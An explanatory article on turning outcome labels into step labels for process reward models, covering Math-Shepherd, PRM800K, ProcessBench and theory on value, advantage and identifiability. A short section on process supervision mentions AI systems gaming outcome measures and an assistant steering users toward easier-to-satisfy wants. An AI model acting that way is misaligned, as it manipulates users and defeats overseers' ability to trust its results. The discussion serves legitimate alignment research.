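# Turning Outcome Labels into Step and Token Labels, and the Errors This Introduces

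## Coarse labels, fine labels and why people convert one into the other

Developers train and select language models with labels that mark outputs as good or bad. A coarse label is one verdict on a whole output, such as "the final answer is right" or "people prefer response A". A fine label is a verdict on one part of an output, which may be a reasoning step, a span of text, or a token (the word or part of a word that a model writes at one time). Coarse labels are often easy to produce, since a program can compare a final answer with an answer key. Fine labels take more work, since somebody has to read and understand each part. Since about 2023, many developers have therefore computed fine labels from coarse ones. This computation relies on assumptions about how the parts of a solution relate to its result, and the labels are wrong where those assumptions fail.

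*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a solution that shows the difference. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote the solution, and human experts looked for the first mistake in it. The solution went roughly as follows.

| Step | Text of the step (condensed) | Step label |
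|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cosine repeats every 360°. | right |
| 2 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°. | right |
| 3 | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°). | wrong |
| 4 | Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and n = 28. | none |

In fact, cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, and the right answer is 152. An outcome label is a coarse label that records whether the final result is right, and here it is "wrong". A trainer who has only that label knows that there is an error somewhere in the four steps. If the trainer makes the whole solution less likely, steps 1 and 2 also become less likely, even though they are correct. The step labels mark steps 1 and 2 as correct and locate the error in step 3.

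Step 4 is hard to label. Cosine is even, so the step follows from what precedes it, but what precedes it is false. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, as an olympiad marker would. So even expert labels depend on a convention, and two datasets can label the same step differently without either being mistaken.

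The generator is the model that wrote the solution, here Qwen2-7B-Instruct. A reward model is a separate model that scores the generator's output. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores whole solutions, and a good one might give the cosine solution a single score of 0.05. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and might give the first three steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.04. To rank complete solutions with a PRM, developers have to combine the step scores into one number, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

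Either kind of reward model can drive Best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. With N = 100, the generator attempts the cosine problem a hundred times and the user sees only the top-ranked attempt. Researchers often judge a PRM by how many final answers come out right this way, but that is an indirect test of whether it can find a bad step. ProcessBench tests the skill directly. It has 3,400 solutions, and for each one a model must name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, *a* on flawed solutions and *b* on sound ones:

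F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A PRM that approves everything has *a* = 0% and *b* = 100%. The plain average of the two is 50%, but the F1 is 0. A PRM with *a* = 40% and *b* = 80% has an F1 of about 53%.

### Human step labels came first

The reward models in this line of work began with outcome labels. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, its collection of grade-school word problems. It labeled each solution by its final answer alone and used the labels to train a "verifier", later called an ORM. At test time, the verifier scored 100 attempts at each problem and the highest-scoring one was selected. The paper already noted that some solutions would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still be labeled correct.

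*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, DeepMind, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task, GSM8K. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers labeled every step before it "correct" and that step and all later ones "incorrect". Although the problems were grade-school math, only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of those because they disagreed too often with the others. After cleaning, 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions remained.

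One model learned to imitate complete human-written solutions, and another learned only from whether its final answers were right. How they compare depends on which errors one counts. They gave wrong final answers at nearly the same rate, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions with right answers, raters found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. These last figures are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both raters see it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

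Surprisingly, although the ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it is easier for a model to learn to recognise correct steps than to work out the answer internally. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to get fine labels from coarse ones, but they cautioned that the effect might be particular to maths problems of this sort, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

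In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (the competition-style MATH dataset) and far more human labels. Labellers marked each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, using neutral mostly for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. They saw the final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer. For nearly all of the data, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

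Lightman and colleagues ranked candidate solutions with their current best PRM and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. They then retrained the PRM and repeated the process, over ten rounds. As a result, only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. Selecting solutions this way makes each label more useful but the dataset less typical of what the generator writes.

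The PRM trained on these labels selected a correct solution for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set when choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote over final answers, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of attempts. But the ORM was trained on different data, a set of ordinary samples ten times larger than the PRM's, so the gap cannot be attributed to the type of label alone.

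A fair test needed many more labels than people could supply at a bearable price, and here Lightman and colleagues replaced the human labellers with their large PRM. They took much smaller reward models and trained them on identical sets of solutions with labels from different origins:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it rejected;
- one verdict per solution from the large PRM, "right" only if it passed every step;
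- one verdict per solution from checking the final answer.

Step labels gave better results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large PRM's whole-solution verdicts also gave better results than the final-answer check, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the PRM's better handling of right answers with wrong reasoning. They think scale explains the earlier near-tie on GSM8K, because a little step supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and more step supervision performs better.

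This is good evidence that fine labels are useful, but weaker evidence about where to get them, because the small models learned from the large PRM's judgements, including its mistakes. The large PRM tended to rate steps too favourably, so the researchers rejected any step it gave more than a 20% chance of being negative. They also show errors it missed, including a probability solution that counts five favourable cases when there are ten.

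### The price of reading every step

Step labels take far more human work than outcome labels. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) compares the two for GSM8K, which has 7,473 training questions. Outcome labels take 7,473 annotations, because one correct answer per question is enough to grade any number of sampled solutions. For step labels, annotators must judge every intermediate step of every sample, which takes 2,619,923 annotations, about 350 times as many.

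Each judgement also takes more expert time as the mathematics gets harder. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level expertise, who still hesitated over competition problems until they received reference solutions. Three experts read each solution, with up to two more when they disagreed, and about 30% of the solutions were discarded, mostly because the experts did not agree. Pandit and colleagues had experts grade olympiad proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Grading and reviewing 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take one person about a century of full-time work. PRM800K's own steps were short lines and much quicker to check, but strong models now rarely fail the problems they came from. During reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and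 reward, the model also produces far more solutions than experts could check.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) give this expense as their reason for labelling steps automatically in *Math-Shepherd*. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still calls obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for PRMs. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two alternatives to human annotation. A language model can judge each step directly, or step labels can be estimated from final answers. Only the second method converts a coarse label into fine ones. It can also give poor results. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low ProcessBench F1, while a model with large-scale step supervision had the best overall score.

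### Right answers are not enough

Besides better scores, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have another motive for using step labels. Uesato and colleagues give an example. Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day; how many masks does he use every two days? Their outcome-trained model correctly found six masks a day, multiplied by two because "there are 2 days in a day", and answered 12. The outcome label is "correct" despite the false statement, because the final answer is right.

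The confusion about masks is harmless, but outcome labels can let through more serious reasoning errors elsewhere. Filtering by final answer removes solutions with wrong answers but keeps those that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and an overseer who checks only results won't notice the bad reasoning. Stronger models still produce such solutions. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) counts about one flagged defect per solution even among a recent model's correct answers to a 2026 mathematics competition.

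*Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning, gives two general reasons to supervise process. A system that learns from an outcome measure eventually has an incentive to game it, and some of the most important tasks, such as policy or forecasts decades ahead, offer hardly any outcomes to learn from. Uesato and colleagues add the example of an assistant trained for total user satisfaction, which may steer its users towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant gets no reward for changing what the user will want later. Lightman and colleagues point out that step supervision also made their system better at maths, so at least in maths, worse performance was not a reason to avoid the safer method.

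There are real objections to labeling steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that in computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training on results has beaten more structured systems. Uesato and colleagues warn that the written reasoning need not reflect the computation inside the network, in which case training on step labels would supervise only the written text.

For Stuhlmüller and Byun, supervising process means judging whether a step is the right thing to do without looking at how things turned out. A step label computed from final answers depends on the outcome, so it is still outcome supervision, applied to individual steps, and the safety argument for process supervision does not automatically carry over to it. Pandit and colleagues similarly argue that existing PRMs measure whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

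### From a label to a system

Conversion methods fall into three families. Sampling methods, such as Math-Shepherd, have a model continue a partial solution several times, then label the latest step by whether, or how often, the continuations reach the right answer. Splitting methods divide a single score for a whole sequence among its tokens or steps. Rationale extraction trains a model to predict the coarse label, then picks out the spans of text that the prediction depends on.

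In all of them, an error can pass through the same stages. A generator writes solutions, and a labelling procedure turns their outcome labels into labels on steps, tokens or spans. A reward model learns from these labels, and its scores are then used to select a system's answers or as the reward for training that system. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) draws these stages as a loop, because the improved system can write the solutions for the next round of labels. Suppose the labelling procedure marks the false identity in step 3 of the cosine solution as correct. The reward model may then learn to score that identity highly, Best-of-N will tend to keep solutions that use it, and a generator trained on the scores will write it more often.

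## What an outcome label can and cannot say about a step

Sampling, splitting and rationale extraction all assign a number to part of a solution, but that number usually measures something other than whether the part is correct.

### Correctness, value and advantage

An unfinished solution to an olympiad number theory problem might end with a valid step that reduces an equation modulo 7. Because the problem is hard, the completer (the model that continues a partial solution so that a program can check the final answer) might succeed in only 10% of its attempts from there. An unfinished solution to a grade-school problem about boxes of pencils might end with the error 3 × 12 = 38, but the completer often corrects it and reaches the right answer 60% of the time.

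Step correctness is whether a step is valid given what precedes it, whoever continues from there. The reduction modulo 7 is correct and the multiplication is not. Step value is the probability that a given completer reaches the right answer after the step. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the partial solution is a state *s*, the next step is an action *a*, and the completer is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing each next step. The step value is then

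Q(*s*, *a*) = the probability of a right final answer if the completer continues after *a*

The wrong step has a higher value than the valid one, 60 to 10. No threshold on value can fix this, because any threshold low enough to accept the valid step, the reduction modulo 7, also accepts the wrong one, 3 × 12 = 38. Math-Shepherd and similar methods compute their hard and soft labels from the success of rollouts. Drawing more rollouts gives a more precise estimate of a step's value, but that value still doesn't measure whether the step is correct.

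The advantage removes much of the effect of the problem's difficulty. It is the value after the step minus V(*s*), the completer's chance of success before it:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Suppose the completer succeeded 4% of the time before the reduction and 90% of the time before the multiplication.

| | Reduction modulo 7 (hard problem) | 3 × 12 = 38 (easy problem) |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | right | wrong |
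| Success rate before the step | 4% | 90% |
| Step value | 10% | 60% |
| Advantage | +6 points | −30 points |

Here the advantage agrees with correctness, but it doesn't always. A step that restates the question is valid but has an advantage of about zero. The advantage can even be negative for a valid step, such as the first step of an elegant method that the completer cannot carry out. Like value, the advantage also depends on the completer.

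### Many sets of step rewards fit the same totals

Whether a trainer can infer the merit of each step from enough outcomes depends on how steps combine into an outcome. The easiest case is a sum, as in an exam where each part earns marks and the student sees only the total.

Suppose the first step of a solution is either A, worth 0.5, or B, worth 0.1, and the second is either C, worth 0.4, or D, worth 0.2. The four possible totals are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If we subtract 0.1 from both first-step values and add it to both second-step values, A, B, C and D are worth 0.4, 0, 0.5 and 0.3, and every total stays the same. But A is now worth less than C instead of more. We can't tell from the totals, however many we have, which set of values is correct, so statisticians call the step values unidentifiable.

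In this example, the totals determine that A's reward is 0.4 higher than B's, since either step can come before C. But this comparison is valid only if C is the same step in both cases. In written reasoning, the text before C contains A or B, so a reward model can score "C after A" and "C after B" independently. It can then move any amount of reward from A to the steps that follow it without changing B's reward. It can even assign the whole outcome to the last step and zero to every earlier one, which fits all the outcome labels perfectly but gives no information about the earlier steps.

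Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this loss of information with a coefficient κ. For any two candidate sets of step rewards, they divide the squared step-by-step difference between the sets by the squared difference between the outcomes they predict. κ is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs. The number of labelled solutions needed to recover the step rewards to a given accuracy grows in proportion to κ. If two sets differ on the steps but agree on every total, κ is infinite.

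They also describe a ten-step task that ends at the first failure. One run scores 1, 1 and −1 and stops there, and another scores 0.1 at each of its ten steps. Both total 1, so the total doesn't show that the first run failed at step 3. A preference between two solutions carries even less information, because it depends only on the difference between their totals.

Outcome labels don't determine how a reward model should judge individual steps, so in practice its judgments depend largely on what it already knows about the subject. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for models rewarded only for correctly judging whole solutions. Their accuracy on whole solutions and their skill at judging steps generally rose together, with correlations between 0.78 and 1.00. This fits Uesato and colleagues' early observation that an ORM's predictions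 tracked human step labels. Transfer from whole solutions to steps was stronger in mathematics than in agent tasks. But one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at judging whole solutions while its ProcessBench F1 fell at later checkpoints. The paper's explanation is that a weaker model can learn to predict that a solution is wrong without basing that prediction on its steps. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started out better at checking steps and kept improving at both.

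### When one wrong step spoils the answer

Mathematical reasoning seems more like a chain, in which every step must be right, than like a sum of the steps. The difference is large for long solutions. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time. On average 99 of them are right, but all 100 are right only about 37% of the time.

If an answer is right exactly when every step is right, a right answer shows that every step is right, while a wrong answer shows only that at least one step is wrong. The four-step cosine solution had a wrong answer, which leaves 15 of the 16 possible patterns of right and wrong steps. Machine-learning researchers call this setting multiple-instance learning, in which labels belong to bags of items and a bag is positive if at least one of its items is. Here the bags are solutions and the positive items are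 errors. A learner can narrow down the errors in a failed solution by comparing it with successful ones, because any step that also occurs in a successful solution must be right. This works well when the same steps recur in many solutions and many solutions succeed.

Even the first inference fails when a right answer is lucky, as in the face-mask problem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) points out that a later step can compensate for a wrong one, so a model may keep earning reward while systematically relying on bad intermediate steps. For example, in the pencil problem, six out of ten continuations from the wrong step 3 × 12 = 38 still reach the right answer, and a trainer who infers right steps from a right answer would mark that step correct each time.

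Even without luck, the chain can make learning from outcomes impractically slow. Ren and Xie prove this with a problem that works like a combination lock with *H* dials, each with two settings, which opens only if every dial is right. The data come from random attempts. With 20 dials, about one attempt in a million succeeds, and every failure gets the same label. Any method that learns from outcomes alone may need a number of attempts proportional to 2^*H*. If somebody labels each dial of a single attempt as right or wrong, that attempt is enough to work out the combination, because each wrong dial has only one other setting.

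Emadi reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step by some factor below 1. The evidence that an outcome carries about a step therefore shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. With 10,000 observed outcomes of a 50-stage process, only about the last 47 stages can be judged from the outcomes if the factor is 0.85, but all 50 can if it is 0.90. More data extend this range only logarithmically. More parallel rollouts help little if their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of them gives no more information than ten independent rollouts. How much this matters in practice depends on the blurring factor, which varies with the model and, Emadi argues, is lower at higher sampling temperatures, where continuations are more diverse.

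### A guarantee for the policy

The surprising main result of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) is a proof that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

Their setting is the friendly one. A solution has *H* steps, each step has an unknown reward, and the outcome R is the sum of these rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The trainer has *n* solutions written by some policy, with one outcome each, and a collection 𝓡 of candidate reward functions. The conversion has three parts:

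- On half of the data, find the candidate r̂ whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed outcomes. This is a least-squares fit, which minimises the sum of (r(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + r(*s_H*, *a_H*) − R)² over the solutions.
- Use r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half.
- Run any reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset with step rewards.

Let J(π) be the true average outcome of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average that the fitted rewards predict for it. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

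|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ *H*^(3/2) · √( C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / *n* )

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions, so halving the error takes four times as many solutions. The error also grows as *H*^(3/2), so if the number of steps doubles, keeping the same error takes eight times as many solutions. The size of the collection 𝓡 has little effect because it enters through a logarithm.

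C is the state-action coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often π takes a given step in a given state and how often the data-collecting policy did. If π always takes a step that occurs in 1% of the data, C is at least 100. A cruder analysis would compare whole solutions instead, which can give a much larger coefficient. In the earlier example of a row of 20 two-way choices, if the data come from coin tosses and π makes the same 20 choices every time, each of those choices appears in half of the data, so C is 2. The complete sequence appears about once in a million attempts, so the coefficient for whole solutions is about a million.

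The fit controls only the sums of rewards over whole solutions, so it is not obvious why coverage of single steps is enough. The fitted rewards might be too high early in a solution and too low by the same amount later, so that the errors cancel. A new policy could then join an early part and a late part that never occurred together in the data, and their errors might not cancel.

Jia and colleagues rule this out with the Markov property, which holds when what follows a state depends only on that state and not on the route to it. When many solutions in the data pass through a state, the data mix all the routes into it with all the routes out of it. If the early error varied between the routes in, the total error would vary too, and the fit would be poor. So at every frequently visited state, the early error is nearly constant, and the late error is nearly the same constant with the opposite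 sign. The errors therefore also cancel in new combinations of routes. States that are rare in the data can be exceptions, but π visits them at most C times as often as the data-collecting policy did.

This argument does not remove the cancelling errors. The fitted reward can be 0.1 too high at one step and 0.1 too low at the next, as with A, B, C and D, and the average for every policy is still correct. The theorem therefore concerns the quality of the resulting policy. It does not guarantee that any single step label is correct, so it does not help someone who wants to use the labels to find errors in reasoning.

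Ren and Xie have since shown that, in this setting, learning from outcome labels alone takes on the order of *H*⁴ solutions if each step reward can be as large as 1, and no algorithm can do better. The known lower limit with step rewards is *H*³. For ten-step solutions, the extra factor of *H* means about ten times as much data, which is acceptable when an outcome label costs a tiny fraction of what a set of step labels does.

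### How far the guarantee reaches

Coverage is the assumption that causes the most trouble for language models. When the state is the whole text so far, two solutions that differ in their first word never share a state again, and by the last step, covering states is the same as covering whole solutions. Jia and colleagues make the same point about token-level training. Their result matters most where different routes can reach the same state, as in robotics. Reasoning might qualify if one could treat "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" as the same state, as Emadi does, but a reward model that reads raw text has to learn that equivalence.

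The theorem and the combination lock are compatible because a chain of steps can satisfy the theorem's first assumption, that the outcome is a sum over steps, only by violating its second, the limit on C. Any outcome can be written as a sum if the state records whether an error has occurred so far. Every step then earns zero except the last, which earns 1 if no error has occurred. In the combination lock, a good policy always reaches the last dial without an error, but random attempts almost never do, so C grows exponentially with the number of dials.

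The theorem also requires the collection 𝓡 to contain the true reward function, which nobody can check for a neural network. Knowing that the true function has a simple form is of limited help. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data while learning, and again finds that outcome and step rewards are nearly equivalent when coverage is good. But it also constructs two-step problems in which the reward depends in a simple way on *d* numbers, and the learner needs on the order of *d*² attempts with step rewards but exponentially many in *d* with outcomes alone.

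The paper also gives a warning that applies to any scheme that makes labels first and trains on them later. A learner that fits a reward model to past outcomes and then uses it to guide exploration can get stuck in regions where it gathers no data that would correct the model. The paper's algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the values together.

### Why advantages are safer rewards than values

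Jia and colleagues also study the case where a trainer can sample continuations, and so can estimate values and advantages directly. They ask which of the two should serve as the step reward, and prove that the advantages of any policy can be used, since a policy that maximises their sum also maximises the true outcome.

The reason is that the advantages form a telescoping sum. Suppose the completer's chance of success starts at 50%, moves to 70% and then 40%, and the solution ends with the right answer, which counts as 100%. The advantages are +20, −30 and +60, which sum to +50. If the solution ends wrongly, the last advantage is −40 and the sum is −50. The intermediate chances cancel, leaving the outcome minus the starting chance, and no choice of steps can change the starting chance. The freedom to shift reward between neighbouring steps, which makes step rewards unidentifiable, therefore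 also makes advantages safe to train on. Estimation errors do not cancel, and the guarantee weakens as they grow and as solutions get longer.

Values lack this property because their sum depends on the route. In the paper's counterexample, a solver first picks method *b* or method *c*, a choice that earns nothing, and then finishes well or badly. Method *b* earns 1 if finished well and 0 if finished badly, and method *c* earns 2/3 and 1/2 respectively. The best plan is to pick *b* and finish well. The values come from a completer that always finishes badly.

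| | True reward | Completer's value | Completer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish *b* well | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for *b*** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| Pick *c* | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Finish *c* well | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Total for *c*** | **2/3** | **7/6** | **2/3** |

A policy trained on the values prefers *c* and loses a third of the achievable reward. The advantages add up to the true totals, so a policy trained on them prefers *b*.

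But at the first decision alone, the advantage of picking *b*, the better method, is 0, and the advantage of picking *c* is 1/2. Anyone who used these numbers as labels for single steps would mark the worse choice as the better one, even though the sums are right. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the general point that whether step rewards preserve the best behaviour depends on how they rank actions by the total reward that follows, and isolated step scores are not enough to determine this.

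Training directly on outcomes can run into the same difficulty. Barzilai and colleagues study a simplified model that chooses one of several fixed skills at each step and learns only from whether the final answer passes a check. They show that training makes a choice more likely exactly when the chance of passing is higher with it than without it. If the correct choices raise that chance by a clear margin, the model provably learns the whole correct chain in a number of rounds that grows with the square of the chain's length. But a poor starting model so often makes mistakes after a correct step that the step may not raise the chance by enough, and training can then settle permanently on wrong steps.

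### Progress under another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, had already built reward models that predict a completer's advantages. They call the reward models process advantage verifiers and the completer the prover. At the time, PRMs with automatically generated labels had improved on ORMs by only 1 to 2%, and Setlur and colleagues suspected that the labels measured the wrong thing.

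Their first example concerns beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each by several candidate steps and retains the best results. One candidate step starts from a promising partial solution and lowers its chance of success by 0.05, while another starts from a less promising one and raises its chance by 0.20. If the search can retain only two results, ranking by value keeps the first and drops the second. They therefore score each step by its value for the model in use (the base model) plus a multiple of its advantage for the prover.

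The prover has to be a different model from the base model, because standard reinforcement learning already compares each step with the average at that point, so adding the base model's own advantages gives the same update as using outcomes alone. The advantages are close to zero if the prover is so weak that it fails from every step, or so strong that it succeeds from every step. When Setlur and colleagues trained on the values of strong provers instead of their advantages, the resulting models only rephrased the question, because a strong prover can still solve a restated problem.

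This choice greatly changes the advantages of the two example steps. Suppose the prover is the earlier completer with *K* attempts and a perfect check on its answers, so that a success rate of *p* becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *K* = 4, the advantage of the valid reduction modulo 7 rises from 6 points to about 19, while the penalty for 3 × 12 = 38 shrinks from 30 points to less than 3. With *K* = 32, the penalty is practically zero, because a prover with that many attempts nearly always reaches the correct answer despite the wrong multiplication.

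In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models on the MATH dataset, *K* = 4 worked better for search than 2 or 32. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself. Beam search with these verifiers was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to pick among complete solutions. When used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the verifiers raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards and reached a given accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The models were small by today's standards, but the gains were far larger than those from earlier automatic labels.

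Jia and colleagues' theorem only partly supports this method, because it assumes a policy that maximises the sum of advantages over a whole solution. Setlur and colleagues' update instead credits each step with the prover's advantage at that step alone, which in the two-method example would add a bonus for picking *c*. Their analysis therefore also requires that the prover not rank steps too differently from the base model.

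They also argue openly that steps should be rewarded for making success more likely, not for being correct, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. This is reasonable if the goal is more right answers, but it means that a false step that happens to help the prover gets a positive score.

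## Labelling steps by sampling continuations

Setlur and colleagues reward a step for making success more likely. Math-Shepherd (December 2023) had already defined a good step similarly, as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. Its method for measuring that potential is now the usual way to turn outcome labels into step labels.

### The Math-Shepherd procedure

The trainer needs problems with reference answers, a generator and a completer, and proceeds as follows:

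1. Sample solutions from the generator and cut each one into steps, usually at line breaks.
2. After each step, give the completer the problem and the solution so far, and sample N rollouts.
3. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the reference answer.
4. Compute the step's label from the results.
5. Train a PRM on the labels.

If *a*₁, …, *a*_N are the answers of the rollouts and *a*\* is the reference answer, the two kinds of label are

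hard label = 1 if *a*_j = *a*\* for at least one *j*, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (the number of rollouts with *a*_j = *a*\*) / N

The pencil problem from the previous section might read: "Three boxes hold 12 pencils each. A teacher gives away 10 pencils and divides the rest equally between two classes. How many does each class get?" The right answer is 13. With N = 4, the labelling might go like this.

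| Step | Answers of the four rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The total is 3 × 12. | 13, 13, 13, 26 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2. 3 × 12 = 38. | 13, 14, 13, 14 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3. 38 − 10 = 28. | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. 28 / 2 = 14. | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 0 | 0 |

After step 2, two of the rollouts redo the multiplication and reach the correct answer. The hard label therefore marks the incorrect multiplication in step 2 as correct and places the first error at step 3. The soft label drops at step 2, but only from 0.75 to 0.5.

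The PRM then learns from the labels by minimising the cross-entropy. For a step with label *y* and PRM score *r*, this is

loss = −[ *y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*) ]

which is smallest when *r* = *y*. Suppose the PRM gives step 2 a score of 0.9. Under the soft label the loss is 1.20, and it would fall to 0.69 if the score fell to 0.5. Under the hard label the loss is only 0.11, and training pushes the score up towards 1. Over many examples, soft labels teach the PRM to estimate the step value Q, while hard labels teach it to estimate the chance of at least one success in N attempts. For a step with a value of 60% and N = 8, that chance is above 99.9%.

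Wang and colleagues nevertheless trained on hard labels because an ordinary language model can learn them by writing one of two special tokens after each step. They saw no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard labels and those trained on soft labels.

Generators with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote 15 solutions per training problem, and LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, completed each partial solution eight times. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. Larger models (LLaMA2-70B for GSM8K and LLemma-34B for MATH) then learned from these labels to score steps. A solution's score was its lowest step score. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when one answer was chosen from 256 attempts. MATH500 is the 500-problem test set that Lightman and colleagues used.

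| Generator | Test set | Majority vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM beats the ORM by about one point on GSM8K and by two to four points on MATH500, where the ORM hardly improves on majority voting. When used as the reward for reinforcement learning, a smaller PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while an ORM raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. The labels were useful even though, at best, they disagreed with human annotators on about one step in seven.

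Training on the automatic labels also produced a better PRM for MATH than training on the human labels of PRM800K. This does not mean that the automatic labels were more accurate. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large and that PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which differ from the LLaMA solutions the PRM had to judge.

### Fewer rollouts for the same labels

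Labelling a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 80 rollouts. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) counts an average of six or seven steps per Math-Shepherd solution, so labelling the whole dataset took more than 20 million rollouts.

Long solutions are worse than the number of rollouts suggests, because a rollout from an early step has to write nearly everything that follows. Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, work out the total. With *n* steps of *s* tokens each, a rollout after step *i* writes about (*n* − *i*)*s* tokens, and all the rollouts together write

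N · *s* · *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

At eight rollouts a step and 50 tokens per step, that is 18,000 tokens for ten steps and 76,000 for twenty.

Much of this work is unnecessary if the trainer only wants the first error, which is nearly all that Lightman and colleagues had used to train their PRM. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. The completer starts from the middle of a flawed solution. If any rollout succeeds, OmegaPRM treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If they all fail, it searches the first half. In the paper's example, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6 and none succeed after step 7, so OmegaPRM labels step 7 as the first error. For a solution of eight steps, testing three partial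 solutions takes 24 rollouts instead of 64. For a solution of *n* steps, the number of partial solutions to test grows with log₂ *n* instead of *n*.

Binary search takes less work but has the same errors as the hard label. In the pencil solution, it would test step 2 and find two successes, then test step 3 and find none. It would therefore mark step 3 as the error, as the exhaustive method did.

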